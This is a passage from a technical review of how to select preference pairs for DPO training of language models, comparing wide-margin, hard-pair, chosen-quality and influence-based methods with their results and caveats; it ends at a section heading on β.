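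Deng and colleagues describe BeeS as strict because a low margin from any one source pushes a pair down the list. This strictness comes more from the conversion in step 3 than from the formula. The formula treats 0.5 as no evidence either way, so values of 0.9 and 0.5 combine to 0.90, which is higher than the result for two values of 0.7, even though the averages are the same. But if the ceiling is 10, the conversion turns a margin of zero into 0.17, and a margin must be at least 4 to reach 0.5, so a small positive margin counts against the pair. A margin of −2 or lower becomes 0 and puts the pair at the bottom of the list unless the other source is at its ceiling. P is therefore useful for ranking pairs, but it shouldn't be read as the chance that a label is correct.

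### What the selected pairs achieved

In the first experiment, Deng and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on 2,000 pairs from each of three datasets: the Reddit summaries (about 93,000 pairs), Anthropic's dialogues (about 86,000) and UltraFeedback (about 61,000). GPT-4 judged the outputs on 400 test prompts each for the summaries and dialogues, and on 805 general questions for UltraFeedback. The table gives win rates in per cent.

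| Training pairs | Reddit summaries | Anthropic dialogues | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 36.75 | 92.00 | 80.99 |
| 2,000 at random | 46.50 | 84.25 | 82.86 |
| 2,000 with widest explicit margins | 66.25 | 82.25 | 91.18 |
| 2,000 with widest implicit margins | 30.75 | 92.25 | 89.81 |
| 2,000 chosen by BeeS | 83.25 | 90.25 | 91.68 |
| 2,000 with most negative explicit margins | 22.00 | 69.75 | 25.84 |
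| 2,000 with most negative implicit margins | 19.75 | 32.00 | 37.02 |

The full dataset is a weak baseline here. On the summaries, training on 2,000 random pairs worked better than training on all 93,000. Each run made two passes through its data, so the full run took about 46 times as many steps and may have gone on too long. Comparing BeeS with the random subset controls for the number of steps, and BeeS did better by 37, 6 and 9 points.

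On the dialogues, training on the full set scored 92.00 and training on the BeeS selection scored 90.25. With only 400 test prompts, each figure has a standard error of about 1.5 points, so the two are hard to tell apart. BeeS used about 2% of the data, but it did not improve quality on this task.

Selecting pairs by only one kind of margin was risky. On the summaries, pairs with the widest implicit margins did 16 points worse than random pairs. On the dialogues, pairs with the widest explicit margins did no better than random, and Deng and colleagues suspect that the reward model was judging unfamiliar material. BeeS avoided both problems. It is unclear why adding the implicit margin, which did worse than random on its own, raised the summary result 17 points above that of the explicit margin alone.

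The bottom two rows are perhaps the best evidence that the sign of a margin is informative. The training loss fell about as quickly on the most negative pairs as on the most positive ones, but the models trained on the negative pairs were far worse. A language model can learn a reversed preference as easily as a correct one, so a falling loss doesn't show that the pairs are good.

The second experiment used AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark on which an automatic judge compares a model's answers to 805 questions with GPT-4 Turbo's. It reports a raw win rate and a length-controlled one, which corrects for the judge's bias toward long answers. Deng and colleagues trained the base and instruct versions of an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on 6,000 pairs, a tenth of the data. They used both the original UltraFeedback and a version whose responses the instruct model generated.

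BeeS beat the full dataset in all four settings, by 3.6 to 4.0 points on raw win rate and by 1.4 to 4.1 points on length-controlled win rate. Shorter training cannot explain the gain this time, because random subsets of the same size did worse than the full dataset on the length-controlled measure in all four settings. Combining sources added little, since the better single source came within 1.3 points of BeeS. But the better source was the implicit margin on one dataset and the explicit margin on the other, and a developer would not know in advance which to use.

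The length-controlled gain over full-data training was 8.0 points for Mistral 7B and 6.5 for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5, but only 0.2 for the 14-billion-parameter Qwen. Deng and colleagues ran each configuration once and gave no error bars, saying that such experiments are costly and "relatively robust". The large gains are probably too big to be explained by variation between runs, but the small ones may not be.

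They also tried BeeS in iterative DPO, where the model generates new responses in each round and a reward model pairs the best with the worst. Keeping 5,000 of the 20,000 pairs in each round raised the final length-controlled win rate from 44.5% to 48.5% for the instruct model and from 29.0% to 32.3% for the base model. Many of the pairs were therefore unnecessary for training, even though they were built to have the largest available margin.

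### Difficulty and the size of the model

In *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, Gao, Li and colleagues (2025) select much the same pairs, but on a different theory. They argue that some pairs are too difficult for a given model, and that training on them harms the model even when the labels are correct.

Their basic measure of a held-out pair's difficulty is its learned step, the training step after which the pair's βm stays above 0.4. At 0.4, the model's implied probability of the recorded preference is about 60%. They tracked 300 test pairs through 40 runs, using four models and ten samples of training data for each. Pairs learned late in one run tended to be learned late in the others, so difficulty seems to depend partly on the pair itself and not only on chance differences between runs.

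Computing the learned step requires testing the model after every update. To save compute, Gao and colleagues instead use the validation loss, which is the DPO loss on a pair under a model that did not train on it. For each of the four models, the average validation loss correlated with the average learned step at 0.92 or more. The validation loss is −log σ(βm), which falls as the implicit margin m rises, so "easy" pairs, which have a low validation loss, are nearly the same as strongly separated pairs here.

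Their method, Selective DPO, splits the dataset in half at random and trains a model on each half. It does this three times, which gives six models and three scores for every pair, each from a model that was not trained on that pair. It then averages the scores, keeps the easiest portion (half, in the case of UltraFeedback) and trains on it from easy to difficult. The scoring takes as much training as three runs on the full dataset, whereas BeeS needs only a brief run of a small model.

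To test whether difficult pairs harm performance, Gao and colleagues trained four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on two datasets, with three random seeds. When they trained on the pairs in order from easy to difficult, performance dropped once they reached the difficult ones. Training on the easy pairs alone, in random order, did about as well as the best point of the sorted runs, so the benefit came from leaving out the difficult pairs, and the order hardly mattered.

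Some of the difficult pairs may well be difficult because they are wrongly labelled. The drop in performance was larger on UltraFeedback, which is known to contain mislabelled pairs, than on the smaller and cleaner dataset. Gao and colleagues also flipped the labels of the most difficult 40% in the smaller dataset, and the drop remained. The result rules out nearly all of those labels being wrong, but many still could have been. If a third were wrong, flipping all of them would leave two thirds wrong.

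To test the claim about capacity, they trained Qwen 2.5 models of three sizes and looked for the share of the data that gave the best result. The estimated optimum was the easiest 64% of the data for the 3B model and the easiest 81% for the 14B model. This fits the idea that larger models can use harder pairs, but it would also fit if bad pairs merely harmed larger models less. Each optimum is the peak of a parabola fitted to scattered results, so the exact percentages deserve little weight.

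If the trend continues, selection should matter less as models grow. The small gain that Deng and colleagues found with the 14-billion-parameter Qwen is consistent with this, but neither group tested a larger model, and today's leading systems are far larger.

Gao and colleagues report that Selective DPO improved win rates on AlpacaEval 2 by 9 to 16% over ordinary DPO. The gain may be partly overstated, because they chose to keep half of UltraFeedback after seeing performance curves on the same 805 questions, although a different judge produced those curves.

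### Removing only the worst pairs

In *RMO*, Ru, Huang and Zhang (2026) accept that weak pairs do harm but do not conclude that only the strongest should be kept. Their method, Reward Margin Optimization, removes a small share of the data, rearranges the rest and adds a term to the loss.

The filter compares each pair's margin under the starting model with its margin under a proxy model trained on the full dataset. It removes a pair if the margin was negative at the start and became more negative with training. It then removes some of the pairs whose margin stays close to zero. The margin is the difference in log-probability between the two responses, with no reference model. Like the implicit margin, it is sensitive to length.

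In the published formula for the thinning step, a pair with margin x stays in the data with probability ½[1 − tanh((|x| − τ)/γ)]. Taken literally, this keeps the small margins and discards the large ones, which is almost certainly a misprint. The margins had a standard deviation of about 140, and the filter removed 6% of the pairs with the threshold τ at 14, so it must have removed the pairs below the threshold.

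Next, the method arranges the remaining pairs so that every batch contains a wide mix of margins. It sorts the pairs by margin and assigns them to the batches in turn, then swaps pairs between batches whenever a swap increases the total variance within them. The extra loss term is λσ((δ̃ − δ)/α), where δ is the pair's margin, δ̃ is the median margin and λ and α are constants. It penalises pairs whose margin is below the median, which pushes the model to separate them further.

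Ru and colleagues tested this on Anthropic's dialogues with four models of 1 to 3 billion parameters. GPT-4o compared each model's answers with the answers the same model gave before preference training. The complete method raised the length-controlled win rate by an average of 5.6 points over ordinary DPO. Filtering alone added 2.8 points when the batches were random, but only 0.9 points when they were already mixed. Keeping the weak pairs and spreading them across batches could therefore achieve much of what filtering did.

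Ru and colleagues also varied the share of pairs they filtered out, using the 1-billion-parameter Llama model. Performance peaked when they removed 10% and fell when they removed more. Selective DPO removes half of UltraFeedback, and BeeS removes at least 90%. The studies use different models, data and measures of margin, so their results don't contradict each other, but a developer can't expect a cutoff from one to work in another.

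### When wider stops helping

Selecting wide-margin pairs from a fixed dataset also changes which prompts remain, so a gain might come from the prompts rather than the wider margins. In *Finding the Sweet Spot*, Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025) avoided this by building different pairs for the same prompts. For each UltraFeedback prompt, they drew 200 responses from the model they were about to train and scored them with a reward model. They treated the scores as normally distributed with mean μ and standard deviation σ (unrelated to the function σ above).

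Xiao and colleagues then picked seven responses per prompt: the highest-scoring, the lowest-scoring, and those with scores nearest to μ, μ ± σ and μ ± 2σ. These can form 21 kinds of pair. They trained four models on each kind, 84 in all, and compared the results with the usual practice of drawing five responses and pairing the best with the worst. The table shows some results for Llama 3 8B Instruct on AlpacaEval 2. The gaps for best and worst responses are averages that assume the scores are normally distributed.

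| Chosen and rejected response | Gap in standard deviations | Length-controlled win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| μ + 2σ and μ + σ | 1 | 34.63 |
| Best and worst of 5 | about 2.3 | 45.23 |
| μ + 2σ and μ − 2σ | 4 | 48.18 |
| Best and worst of 200 | about 5.5 | 43.11 |

The results support wide margins up to a point. Narrow pairs did badly, and pairs two standard deviations either side of the mean (μ ± 2σ) beat the usual practice of pairing the best and worst of five responses by about 3 points. But the widest pairs did worse than the usual practice. Drawing 400 responses widened the gap between the μ ± 2σ pairs, which scored 50.71%, and the widest pairs, which scored 42.01%.

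In the runs with 400 responses, making the rejected response worse helped slightly at first, but using the very worst one did considerable harm. Pairing the best response with an average one gave 48.21%, pairing it with one at μ − 2σ gave 49.09%, and pairing it with the very worst gave 42.01%.

Xiao and colleagues attribute the decline to overfitting, because the training loss was lowest on the most extreme pairs even though the models were worse. They add that a very large reward gap saturates the loss and leaves little to learn from. This is doubtful, because the DPO loss depends on the implicit margin, which starts at zero for every pair whatever the reward model's score. Perhaps the worst of 200 answers is often obviously broken, for example by endless repetition, and the model learns only to avoid that.

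The method they finally recommend uses the worst of five responses as the rejected one and the best of a much larger number as the chosen one. With this method, drawing more responses improved all four models, apart from a slight dip for one between 100 and 200 responses. Drawing more responses widens the margin between the pair, but it also improves the chosen response, and that improvement may be what helps.

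A study that held the quality of the chosen responses roughly constant lends this some support. In *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences*, Tsai, Nanda and colleagues (2026) re-implemented Direct Nash Optimization, which repeats a cycle of sampling, rating and DPO training. In each of three rounds, the model writes several responses to a prompt, then GPT-4o adds one of its own and rates them all from 0 to 6. The chosen response must be rated 5 or 6, and the rejected one must score lower by at least a set margin, which they varied from one to five for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct.

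| Required margin | Pairs | Average rating of rejected responses | Length-controlled win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 148,764 | 3.70 | 36.60 |
| 2 | 55,402 | 3.39 | 37.72 |
| 3 | 24,926 | 2.01 | 38.99 |
| 4 | 13,575 | 1.42 | 37.38 |
| 5 | 1,815 | 0.92 | 38.13 |

The average rating of the chosen responses stayed between 5.8 and 6.0 across all settings. The rejected responses became much worse and the number of pairs fell by a factor of 82, yet the win rate moved by only 2.4 points. The win rate peaked at a margin of three, but each setting had a single run, and Tsai and colleagues treat differences of a few points as suggestive at most. Another of their runs, which used a margin of two in a different training set-up, scored six points higher than the margin-two run in the table. GPT-4o also both rated the responses and acted as the final judge.

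Training on 1,815 strongly separated pairs worked as well as training on 148,764 mostly weaker ones, but the stricter margin did not clearly improve quality. The wide margins may have made up for the lost data, or most of the data may never have been needed. Telling which would require a run on 1,815 pairs drawn at random from the larger set, which the sweep did not include.

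## The case for closely matched pairs and for other selection measures

The DPO gradient gives a reason to avoid pairs that the model already separates strongly. At β = 0.1, a pair with an implicit margin of 30 has a weight of 0.0047, compared with 0.05 for a pair the model does not yet separate. Ten of the strongly separated pairs therefore have less combined weight than one unseparated pair, though each takes just as much compute to process. A developer with limited compute might do better to train on pairs that the model still ranks incorrectly or barely separates.

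### Keeping the smallest implicit margins

Qi, Xu and Jin (2025) turn this idea into a selection method in *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap*. They justify it with information theory as well as the gradient. If p = σ(βm) is the model's probability of the recorded preference, where m is the margin, then its uncertainty about the label is the entropy −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p). The entropy peaks at 1 bit when the margin is zero (p = ½) and falls to about 0.28 bits at a margin of 30.

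Both arguments are incomplete. The gradient argument covers only the weight, but the size of the update also depends on how much the two responses differ, because the gradients of two nearly identical responses almost cancel. The argument from information theory assumes that every surprising label is informative, but if the raters themselves would split evenly on a pair, a surprising label is mostly noise, however uncertain the model was.

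The selection procedure is short:

1. Take a public model that has already had preference training, along with the version of it from before that training.
2. Use the two to compute the implicit margin of every pair in the dataset.
3. Sort the pairs from the smallest margin to the largest and keep the first 10%.

Qi and colleagues' algorithm sorts pairs by their signed margins, so it selects the pairs with the most negative margins first. They leave negative margins out of their argument because they hold that well-labelled data should not contain them. But these are the pairs on which an already aligned model disagrees most with the label, so they are the most likely to be mislabelled.

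The model that computes the margins is also usually different from the model trained on the selected pairs. For the model being trained, every implicit margin starts at zero, so every pair starts with the same weight. The gradient argument applies to this model only if both models would learn to separate the same pairs easily.

Qi and colleagues tested the method on UltraFeedback and three other datasets, computing the margins with an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. They then trained a 2-billion-parameter Gemma reward model and scored it on RewardBench. They also used DPO to train Tülu-3-8B-SFT, an openly released model whose only post-training was supervised fine-tuning. The second table gives the resulting model's length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.

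| Reward-model accuracy (%) | Smallest 10% | Random 10% | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHP (385,000 pairs) | 70.56 | 68.82 | 70.08 |
| Skywork (77,000) | 75.88 | 71.89 | 78.12 |
| UltraFeedback (61,000) | 73.27 | 70.18 | 73.91 |
| RLHFlow (100,000) | 75.24 | 73.92 | 75.62 |

| DPO win rate (%) | Smallest 10% | Random 10% | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHP | 17.92 | 16.58 | 17.84 |
| Skywork | 20.56 | 19.60 | 18.13 |
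| UltraFeedback | 18.41 | 17.53 | 18.44 |
| RLHFlow | 19.85 | 18.57 | 18.74 |

The selected pairs beat random ones in all eight comparisons, so the margin identifies useful data. The advantage in DPO is modest, at about one point. The selected pairs produced a better reward model than the full dataset in only one of four datasets. On Skywork, accuracy on reasoning questions fell from 83.5% to 61.4%. Qi and colleagues say their reward models beat full-data training in over 67.5% of cases, but counting totals and sub-scores in their results gives 11 out of 20.

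On SHP, keeping 5% of pairs instead of 10% cut reward-model accuracy from 70.56% to 62.83%. Five per cent of SHP is about 19,000 pairs, three times as many as the 10% of UltraFeedback that gave 73.27% accuracy, so a shortage of data probably does not explain the drop. Perhaps so many pairs at the very bottom of the ranking are mislabelled that the method works only when it also keeps pairs ranked above them.

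### Measuring how far the model has to go

A small implicit margin can mean that the model has not yet learned a clear preference or that there is no clear preference to learn. Adding the explicit margin helps to distinguish the two. Huang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Larger or Smaller Reward Margins to Select Preferences for Alignment?*, note that in the best model each pair's implicit margin, multiplied by β, equals its reward gap. The difference between the two is therefore the distance that training still has to cover. Their measure, alignment potential, is

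$$M_{AP} = \big|r(x,y_c)-r(x,y_r)\big| - \big|\hat r(x,y_c)-\hat r(x,y_r)\big|$$

where r is a reward model's score and r̂ is the score implied by the language model itself. The three invented pairs below show how it differs from the simpler measures. The implicit margins already include β.

| Pair | Explicit margin | Implicit margin | Alignment potential |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6.0 | 5.5 | 0.5 |
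| B | 4.0 | 0.5 | 3.5 |
| C | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.4 |

Pair A is a clear preference that the model has already learned, pair B is a clear preference that it has yet to learn, and pair C is close to a tie. Ranking them by widest explicit margin gives the order A, B, C, ranking by smallest implicit margin gives C, B, A, and ranking by alignment potential gives B, A, C.

The ranking depends on β, because β multiplies only the implicit margins. If β were five times smaller, A would score 4.9 and B 3.9, so A would rank first, as it does under the explicit margin. If β were ten times larger, C would rank first with −0.5, followed by B with −1 and A with −49. Huang and colleagues list the need to tune β as a limitation. It is a serious one, because the wrong value reduces the measure to one of the two it was meant to improve on.

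The absolute values in alignment potential protect against wrong labels. In one pair from their data, the reward model scored a wrong answer 6.2 points above the correct one, while the language model favoured the correct answer by 5.5. Subtracting the signed margins gives 11.7, nearly seven times the dataset's average for that measure, and would make this mislabelled pair a top choice. With absolute values the pair scores 0.7, below the average of about 1.3. The method of Qi and colleagues has no such protection. However, alignment potential also gives a low score to correctly labelled pairs on which the language model is confidently wrong, and those would be excellent training data.

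The usual implicit margin is zero before DPO training, so Huang and colleagues instead used a score from SimPO, a relative of DPO that has no reference model. The score is β times a response's average log-probability per token. It measures which response the starting model is more likely to write, not anything the model has learned from preference training, so "implicit margin" has a different meaning here than in Qi and colleagues' method.

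The main test used the top 40% of about 60,000 pairs to train Llama 3 8B Instruct and Gemma 2 9B with SimPO. Compared with training on a random 40%, this raised the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 by 2.5 points for Llama and 6.2 points for Gemma. On Arena-Hard, a similar benchmark with harder questions, the gains were 4.7 and 7.1 points. Selecting by either margin alone also beat random selection, but by less.

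The method was less effective for expanding a dataset. Huang and colleagues had the models rewrite 10,000 prompts to make new ones, kept the 10,000 new pairs with the highest potential, and compared them with 10,000 extra pairs built from ordinary UltraFeedback prompts. For Llama trained with SimPO, the selected pairs led to an AlpacaEval 2 score 8.0 points higher than the ordinary pairs did. In the other three combinations of model and training method, the advantage was between 0.2 and 1.3 points.

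They also prove that always training on the pair with the largest remaining distance cuts the error to a given fraction in fewer than half the steps random sampling needs. The proof uses the true rewards and exact preference probabilities, so the sampler can never pick a mislabelled pair. Both samplers also converge toward the same optimum, so the result suggests a way to save compute but gives no reason to expect a better final model.

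### The quality of the chosen response

All of these methods rank pairs by some difference between two responses. Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, argue that the difference is the wrong thing to look at, and that the chosen response matters far more than its distance from the rejected one. Let $p_c$ be the distribution that the chosen responses come from and $p_r$ the distribution of the rejected ones. If the two responses in a pair are independent draws, the model that minimises the DPO loss is

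$$\pi_{\mathrm{DPO}}(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\left(\frac{p_c(y\mid x)}{p_r(y\mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

This holds whether or not the Bradley-Terry model is true. Training makes a response more probable if it is more common among the chosen responses than among the rejected ones. Suppose a developer replaces some bad rejected responses with much worse ones. If neither kind ever appears among the chosen responses, the ratio of chosen to rejected frequency is about zero for both, and the trained model barely changes.

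Pan and colleagues tested the idea on Tülu-3-8B-SFT, using a large reward model to rank five responses per prompt. On UltraFeedback, when the chosen response was always the best, changing the rejected response from the second best to the worst raised the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 33.6% to 36.5%. When the rejected response was always the worst, changing the chosen response from the second worst to the best raised the win rate from 25.8% to 36.5%.

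Improving the chosen response also widens the gap between it and the rejected response, so this comparison alone cannot separate the two effects. A further experiment varied the quality of the chosen responses and the size of the gap independently. Quality is the average reward-model score of the chosen responses, and higher (less negative) is better.

| Quality of chosen responses | Average gap | Win rate (%) |
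|---|---|---|
| −2.98 | 3.54 | 33.0 |
| −2.98 | 1.92 | 31.6 |
| −3.56 | 4.51 | 29.2 |
| −3.56 | 1.34 | 28.4 |
| −5.15 | 3.45 | 24.3 |
| −6.59 | 1.49 | 21.3 |

The win rate follows the first column almost perfectly. Each extra point of gap raised the win rate by 0.3 to 0.9 points when the chosen responses were identical, while each extra point of quality raised it by 2.3 to 4.0 points when the gap was roughly constant. These figures are averages over three runs, which is more than most experiments in this area use.

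This casts doubt on the case for wide margins. They may help mainly because pairs with wide margins tend to have good chosen responses. The gains that Xiao and colleagues found from drawing more candidates for the chosen response fit this explanation.

Pan and colleagues also study a version of DPO in which the chosen responses stay fixed while the model keeps generating the rejected ones. For small β, its gradient is approximately that of SFT on the chosen responses plus a KL penalty. The rejected responses have no effect at first order because the average gradient of log π over the model's own samples is zero. On UltraFeedback, this version of DPO scored 37.6% and continued SFT scored 35.8%, so the rejected responses helped a little.

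### Learning from two weak responses

In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) found that a model can learn a lot from pairs in which both responses are worse than its own. We would not expect this if the quality of the chosen response limited what a model can learn. They propose that the difference between two responses is enough to improve a model, even when SFT on the better one would harm it.

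Their simplest experiment used the number of bold section headings as a stand-in for quality. A 3-billion-parameter Llama model averaged 5.9 headings per response before this training. SFT on responses with three headings lowered the average to 4.4. DPO on pairs with three headings in the chosen response and two in the rejected one raised it to 81.1, and the model made nearly every word a heading. Reversing the pairs lowered the average to 1.1, and pairs with equal numbers of headings left it almost unchanged at 6.1.

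Pan and colleagues' formula predicts this behaviour. They note that when β = 1 and the rejected responses come from the reference model, the trained model reproduces the chosen distribution, which they take as support for a ceiling. But β is normally much smaller. Suppose good answers make up 20% of the reference model's output and 30% of the chosen responses. At β = 1, the optimal model gives good answers 30% of the time. At β = 0.1, the exponent 1/β is 10 and the share rises to 98%. With a small β, the optimal model greatly exaggerates whatever distinguishes the chosen responses from the rejected ones.

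Geng and colleagues also tested the idea at a realistic scale by replacing the preference data in Tülu 3, a well-known open training recipe. The original data consists of responses from many strong models, which GPT-4o rated at a cost of about $10,000. They instead used responses from two small Qwen models, always marking the 3-billion-parameter model's response as chosen and the 1.5-billion-parameter model's as rejected. Tülu-3-8B-SFT averaged 57.2 on 11 benchmarks before preference training, 63.4 after training on the Qwen pairs, and 63.0 after training on the original pairs. The 3-billion-parameter Qwen model itself scored 57.5, about the same as Tülu-3-8B-SFT before preference training.

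A proof for a much simpler kind of model, logistic regression, explains how this can happen. The true answer corresponds to a direction θ\*, and each of two teachers has its own direction, $\theta_c$ and $\theta_r$, all of length one. Training the student to prefer the better teacher's labels moves it, on average, along $\theta_c - \theta_r$, and

$$\langle \theta_c - \theta_r,\; \theta^* \rangle = \cos(\theta_c,\theta^*) - \cos(\theta_r,\theta^*) > 0$$

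For teachers that are 70% and 60% accurate, the cosines are 0.59 and 0.31, so the movement has a component of 0.28 towards the truth even though both teachers are poor. The rest of the movement comes from the teachers' mistakes. In high dimensions, these mistakes are almost always unrelated to the student's, so they do little harm at first. Geng and colleagues calculate that a student that is 80% accurate would benefit from at least 90% of such pairs of teachers when there are more than 2,000 dimensions. After a limited amount of training, the benefit ends and the student starts to learn the teachers' mistakes.

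Geng and colleagues trained on all 21 pairings of seven Qwen models to see how much the size of the gap matters. Performance improved as the average gap grew to about 0.55 on a five-point scale, then levelled off. Two pairings made the model worse. In these, a 72-billion-parameter model's responses were preferred to those of a 32- or 14-billion-parameter model. Geng and colleagues suspect that both responses were so much better than the model's own that making the rejected one less likely suppressed good behaviour.

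Both groups trained the same starting model, so the choice of model does not explain their disagreement. Their findings on the gap may not conflict, because Geng and colleagues found that a wider gap helped only up to a point, and the narrowest average gap in the table above may already be past it, though the two scales are not comparable.

The disagreement about the chosen response is harder to explain. Geng and colleagues found that improving it beyond the level of the model being trained made little difference. Pan and colleagues still gained 5.6 points by replacing the second-best response with the best. Good style may raise scores more on AlpacaEval 2, where Pan and colleagues found their largest effects, than on the knowledge and mathematics tests that make up much of the 11 benchmarks. But the Qwen pairs also beat the Tülu 3 pairs on AlpacaEval 2, by 36.1% to 32.8%, so this is at best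 a partial explanation.

### Pairs that help one model and harm another

The strong pairs that harmed Tülu might well have helped a larger model. In October 2025, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding Valuable Preference Data for Large Language Model Alignment*, made this their main claim: the value of a pair depends on the model that trains on it. They measure value by influence, which estimates how much training on pair d would lower the loss on a separate validation set:

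$$\mathrm{IF}(d) = \nabla \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{val}}(\pi)^{\top}\,\nabla \ell(\pi; d)$$

A pair's influence is large when its gradient points the same way as the average gradient for the validation set. Both gradients depend on the current model, so the same pair's influence can be high for one model and low for another.

Pairs with moderate influence may be better to train on than those with the most. Zhang and colleagues divided 5,000 UltraFeedback pairs into thirds by influence and continued training two small models on each third. The least influential third raised the loss on test pairs. The most influential third lowered it at first and then raised it, while the average margin kept growing, which suggests that a minority of pairs were gaining very large margins at the expense of the rest. Only the middle third produced steady improvement. They attribute this to errors in the validation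 labels, since the pairs that match those labels most closely are partly matching the errors. The test set had only 300 pairs, and the comparison measured losses and margins, not the quality of what the models wrote.

Computing the influence of those 5,000 pairs took about 10 hours for a 1-billion-parameter model. The method, LossDiff-IRM, approximates influence with two scores that together took 5 minutes to compute. One is the implicit margin after an epoch of training. The other is the difference between a pair's DPO loss under the current model and its loss under a copy that has also trained on the validation set. LossDiff-IRM keeps a pair only if it falls in the middle range on both scores, which leaves 52 to 64% of the data.

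On AlpacaEval questions, Llama 3.1 8B trained with DPO on the selected pairs beat its SFT version 87.1% of the time. Training on all the data gave 78.4%, and selection by alignment potential gave 80.9%. For Qwen3 8B the three figures were 71.5%, 63.9% and 71.1%, so the advantage over alignment potential nearly disappeared. Models trained only on the discarded pairs still beat their SFT versions, but less often, with win rates of 61.2% and 58.3%.

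The evidence that a pair's value depends on the model is weaker than the evidence that the method works. The selected sets overlapped more for models from the same family than for models from different families, which is consistent with the claim. But selecting a pair for one model and not another doesn't show that the pair would harm the second model. Qi and colleagues came closer to testing that. They selected Skywork pairs with Llama, Gemma and Tülu models and trained a Gemma reward model on each selection, which gave accuracies of 75.9%, 74.9% and 75.0% respectively. The Gemma selection did slightly worse than the others, even though the same model was used for selection and training. Gao and colleagues, who developed Selective DPO, likewise found that four models tended to learn the same pairs late.

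### Which disagreements come from the word "hard"

In *Are Easier or Harder Examples Better?*, a recent ICLR study, Wibisono, Ismail and colleagues try to isolate the effect of difficulty. They assume access to an oracle reward model, so the true gap between the two responses is known for every pair. They compare easy (wide-gap) and hard (narrow-gap) pairs for reward models, DPO and GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method that compares several responses to the same prompt. Easy pairs gave better results throughout, particularly with smaller models, and the advantage remained when they added noise to the rewards. The easiest 20% often matched or beat the full dataset.

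With an oracle, a developer can't mistake a mislabelled pair for a hard one, so the result suggests that narrow gaps are themselves a disadvantage. However, wide-gap pairs will tend to have better chosen responses, so their advantage could still come from the quality of the chosen response, the factor that Pan and colleagues identified.

The studies use "hard" for several different properties:

| Work | A pair is hard if | Pairs to keep |
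|---|---|---|
| Wibisono and colleagues | the true reward gap is narrow | easy |
| Gao and colleagues | its DPO loss is high under models trained on other pairs from the dataset | easy |
| Qi and colleagues | its implicit margin is small or negative under an outside model | hard |
| Huang and colleagues | the untrained model is about equally likely to write either response | hard, if the explicit margin is wide |

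Some of the conflict disappears once these two kinds of difficulty are separated. Both Wibisono and colleagues and Huang and colleagues would train on pair B from the earlier example. The first group would class it as easy because one response is clearly better, and the second would class it as hard because the model doesn't yet favour that response.

Alignment potential and BeeS also conflict less than they seem to, because they use the implicit margin for different purposes. BeeS ranks pair A first because both of its margins are wide, whereas alignment potential ranks it well below B. Deng and colleagues compute the implicit margin with a separate small model and use it as further evidence of whether the label is right. Huang and colleagues compute it with the model they are about to train and use it to estimate what that model has left to learn. A wide implicit margin can therefore suggest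 both that the label is right, which favours selecting the pair, and that the model has little left to learn from it, which counts against selecting it.

This does not resolve the conflict between Qi and colleagues and the advocates of easy pairs. A pair's DPO loss rises as its implicit margin falls, so Selective DPO and Qi and colleagues' method rank pairs by almost the same quantity but keep opposite ends of the ranking. In Qi and colleagues' comparison, reward models trained on Selective DPO's pairs were more accurate overall than those trained on random pairs on all four datasets, but 0.1 to 2.8 points less accurate than those trained on the pairs with the smallest margins. In DPO training, Selective DPO's length-controlled win rates were no better than random selection's and 1.3 to 3.1 points below those of Qi and colleagues' method. However, Selective DPO kept only 10% of the data in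 that comparison, whereas Gao and colleagues had kept half of UltraFeedback. Qi and colleagues also describe Selective DPO as selecting by policy margin and reward-model uncertainty, which doesn't match the validation-loss procedure that Gao and colleagues published, so they may have tested a different method.

Qi and colleagues' result conflicts most sharply with that of Deng and colleagues, who found that training on the 2,000 UltraFeedback pairs with the most negative implicit margins gave a win rate of 37%, compared with 83% for random pairs. Qi and colleagues took the lowest 10% of the same ranking on the same dataset, about 6,100 pairs, and did slightly better than random. The two studies used different models to compute the margins. A stronger model may produce fewer negative margins, in which case Qi and colleagues' selection would be mostly near ties. Rerunning their method without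 the negative-margin pairs would show whether the benefit comes from near ties, as their theory requires, or from pairs on which the label and the model disagree.

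## The case for holding training close to a reference model

Selecting preference pairs does not limit how far training moves the model. There are two reasons to also keep it close to a reference model. First, even the best pairs cover a tiny part of what a language model can write, and they give little information about the rest. Second, without a constraint, the model that best meets the training objective gives the same answer to a prompt every time.

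### Why distance makes a reward unreliable

Suppose a developer fits a reward to judgements on responses that the reference model wrote, and the fitted reward gaps between such responses have a mean squared error of ε². A model π that writes other responses may run into larger errors. Averaging over π's responses is the same as averaging over the reference model's responses with each one weighted by π/$\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, so the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality gives

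$$\mathbb{E}\big[|\text{error}|\big] \le \sqrt{C^{\pi}\,\varepsilon^2}, \qquad C^{\pi} = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right]$$

The error here is in the reward gap between a response from π and one from the reference model. The coverage coefficient $C^{\pi}$ equals 1 when the two models are identical. If π always gives an answer that the reference model gives one time in 100, the coefficient is 100 and the error can be ten times as large. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2025) build their method on this bound in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*.

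The bound describes the worst case, and a reward that generalises well will do better. But training raises the probability of the responses with the highest fitted reward, so it favours those whose reward is overestimated. Fresh judgements on the model's new responses would correct such errors, but collecting them takes extra work. The case for staying close to the reference model is therefore strongest when training uses a fixed set of pairs, as DPO normally does.

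A constraint is needed even when the reward is perfect. Without one, the best model puts all its probability on the single highest-reward response. Suppose 60 raters in 100 prefer recipes in grams and 40 prefer cups, and the reference model uses each half the time. At β = 1 the best model uses grams 60% of the time. At β = 0.1, a common setting, it uses grams 98% of the time, which protects the minority very little. With no constraint it always uses grams and, as Raheja and Pochhi point out, ignores minority preferences. That hardly matters for arithmetic, but it matters for anything on which people reasonably differ.

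### What β does in DPO

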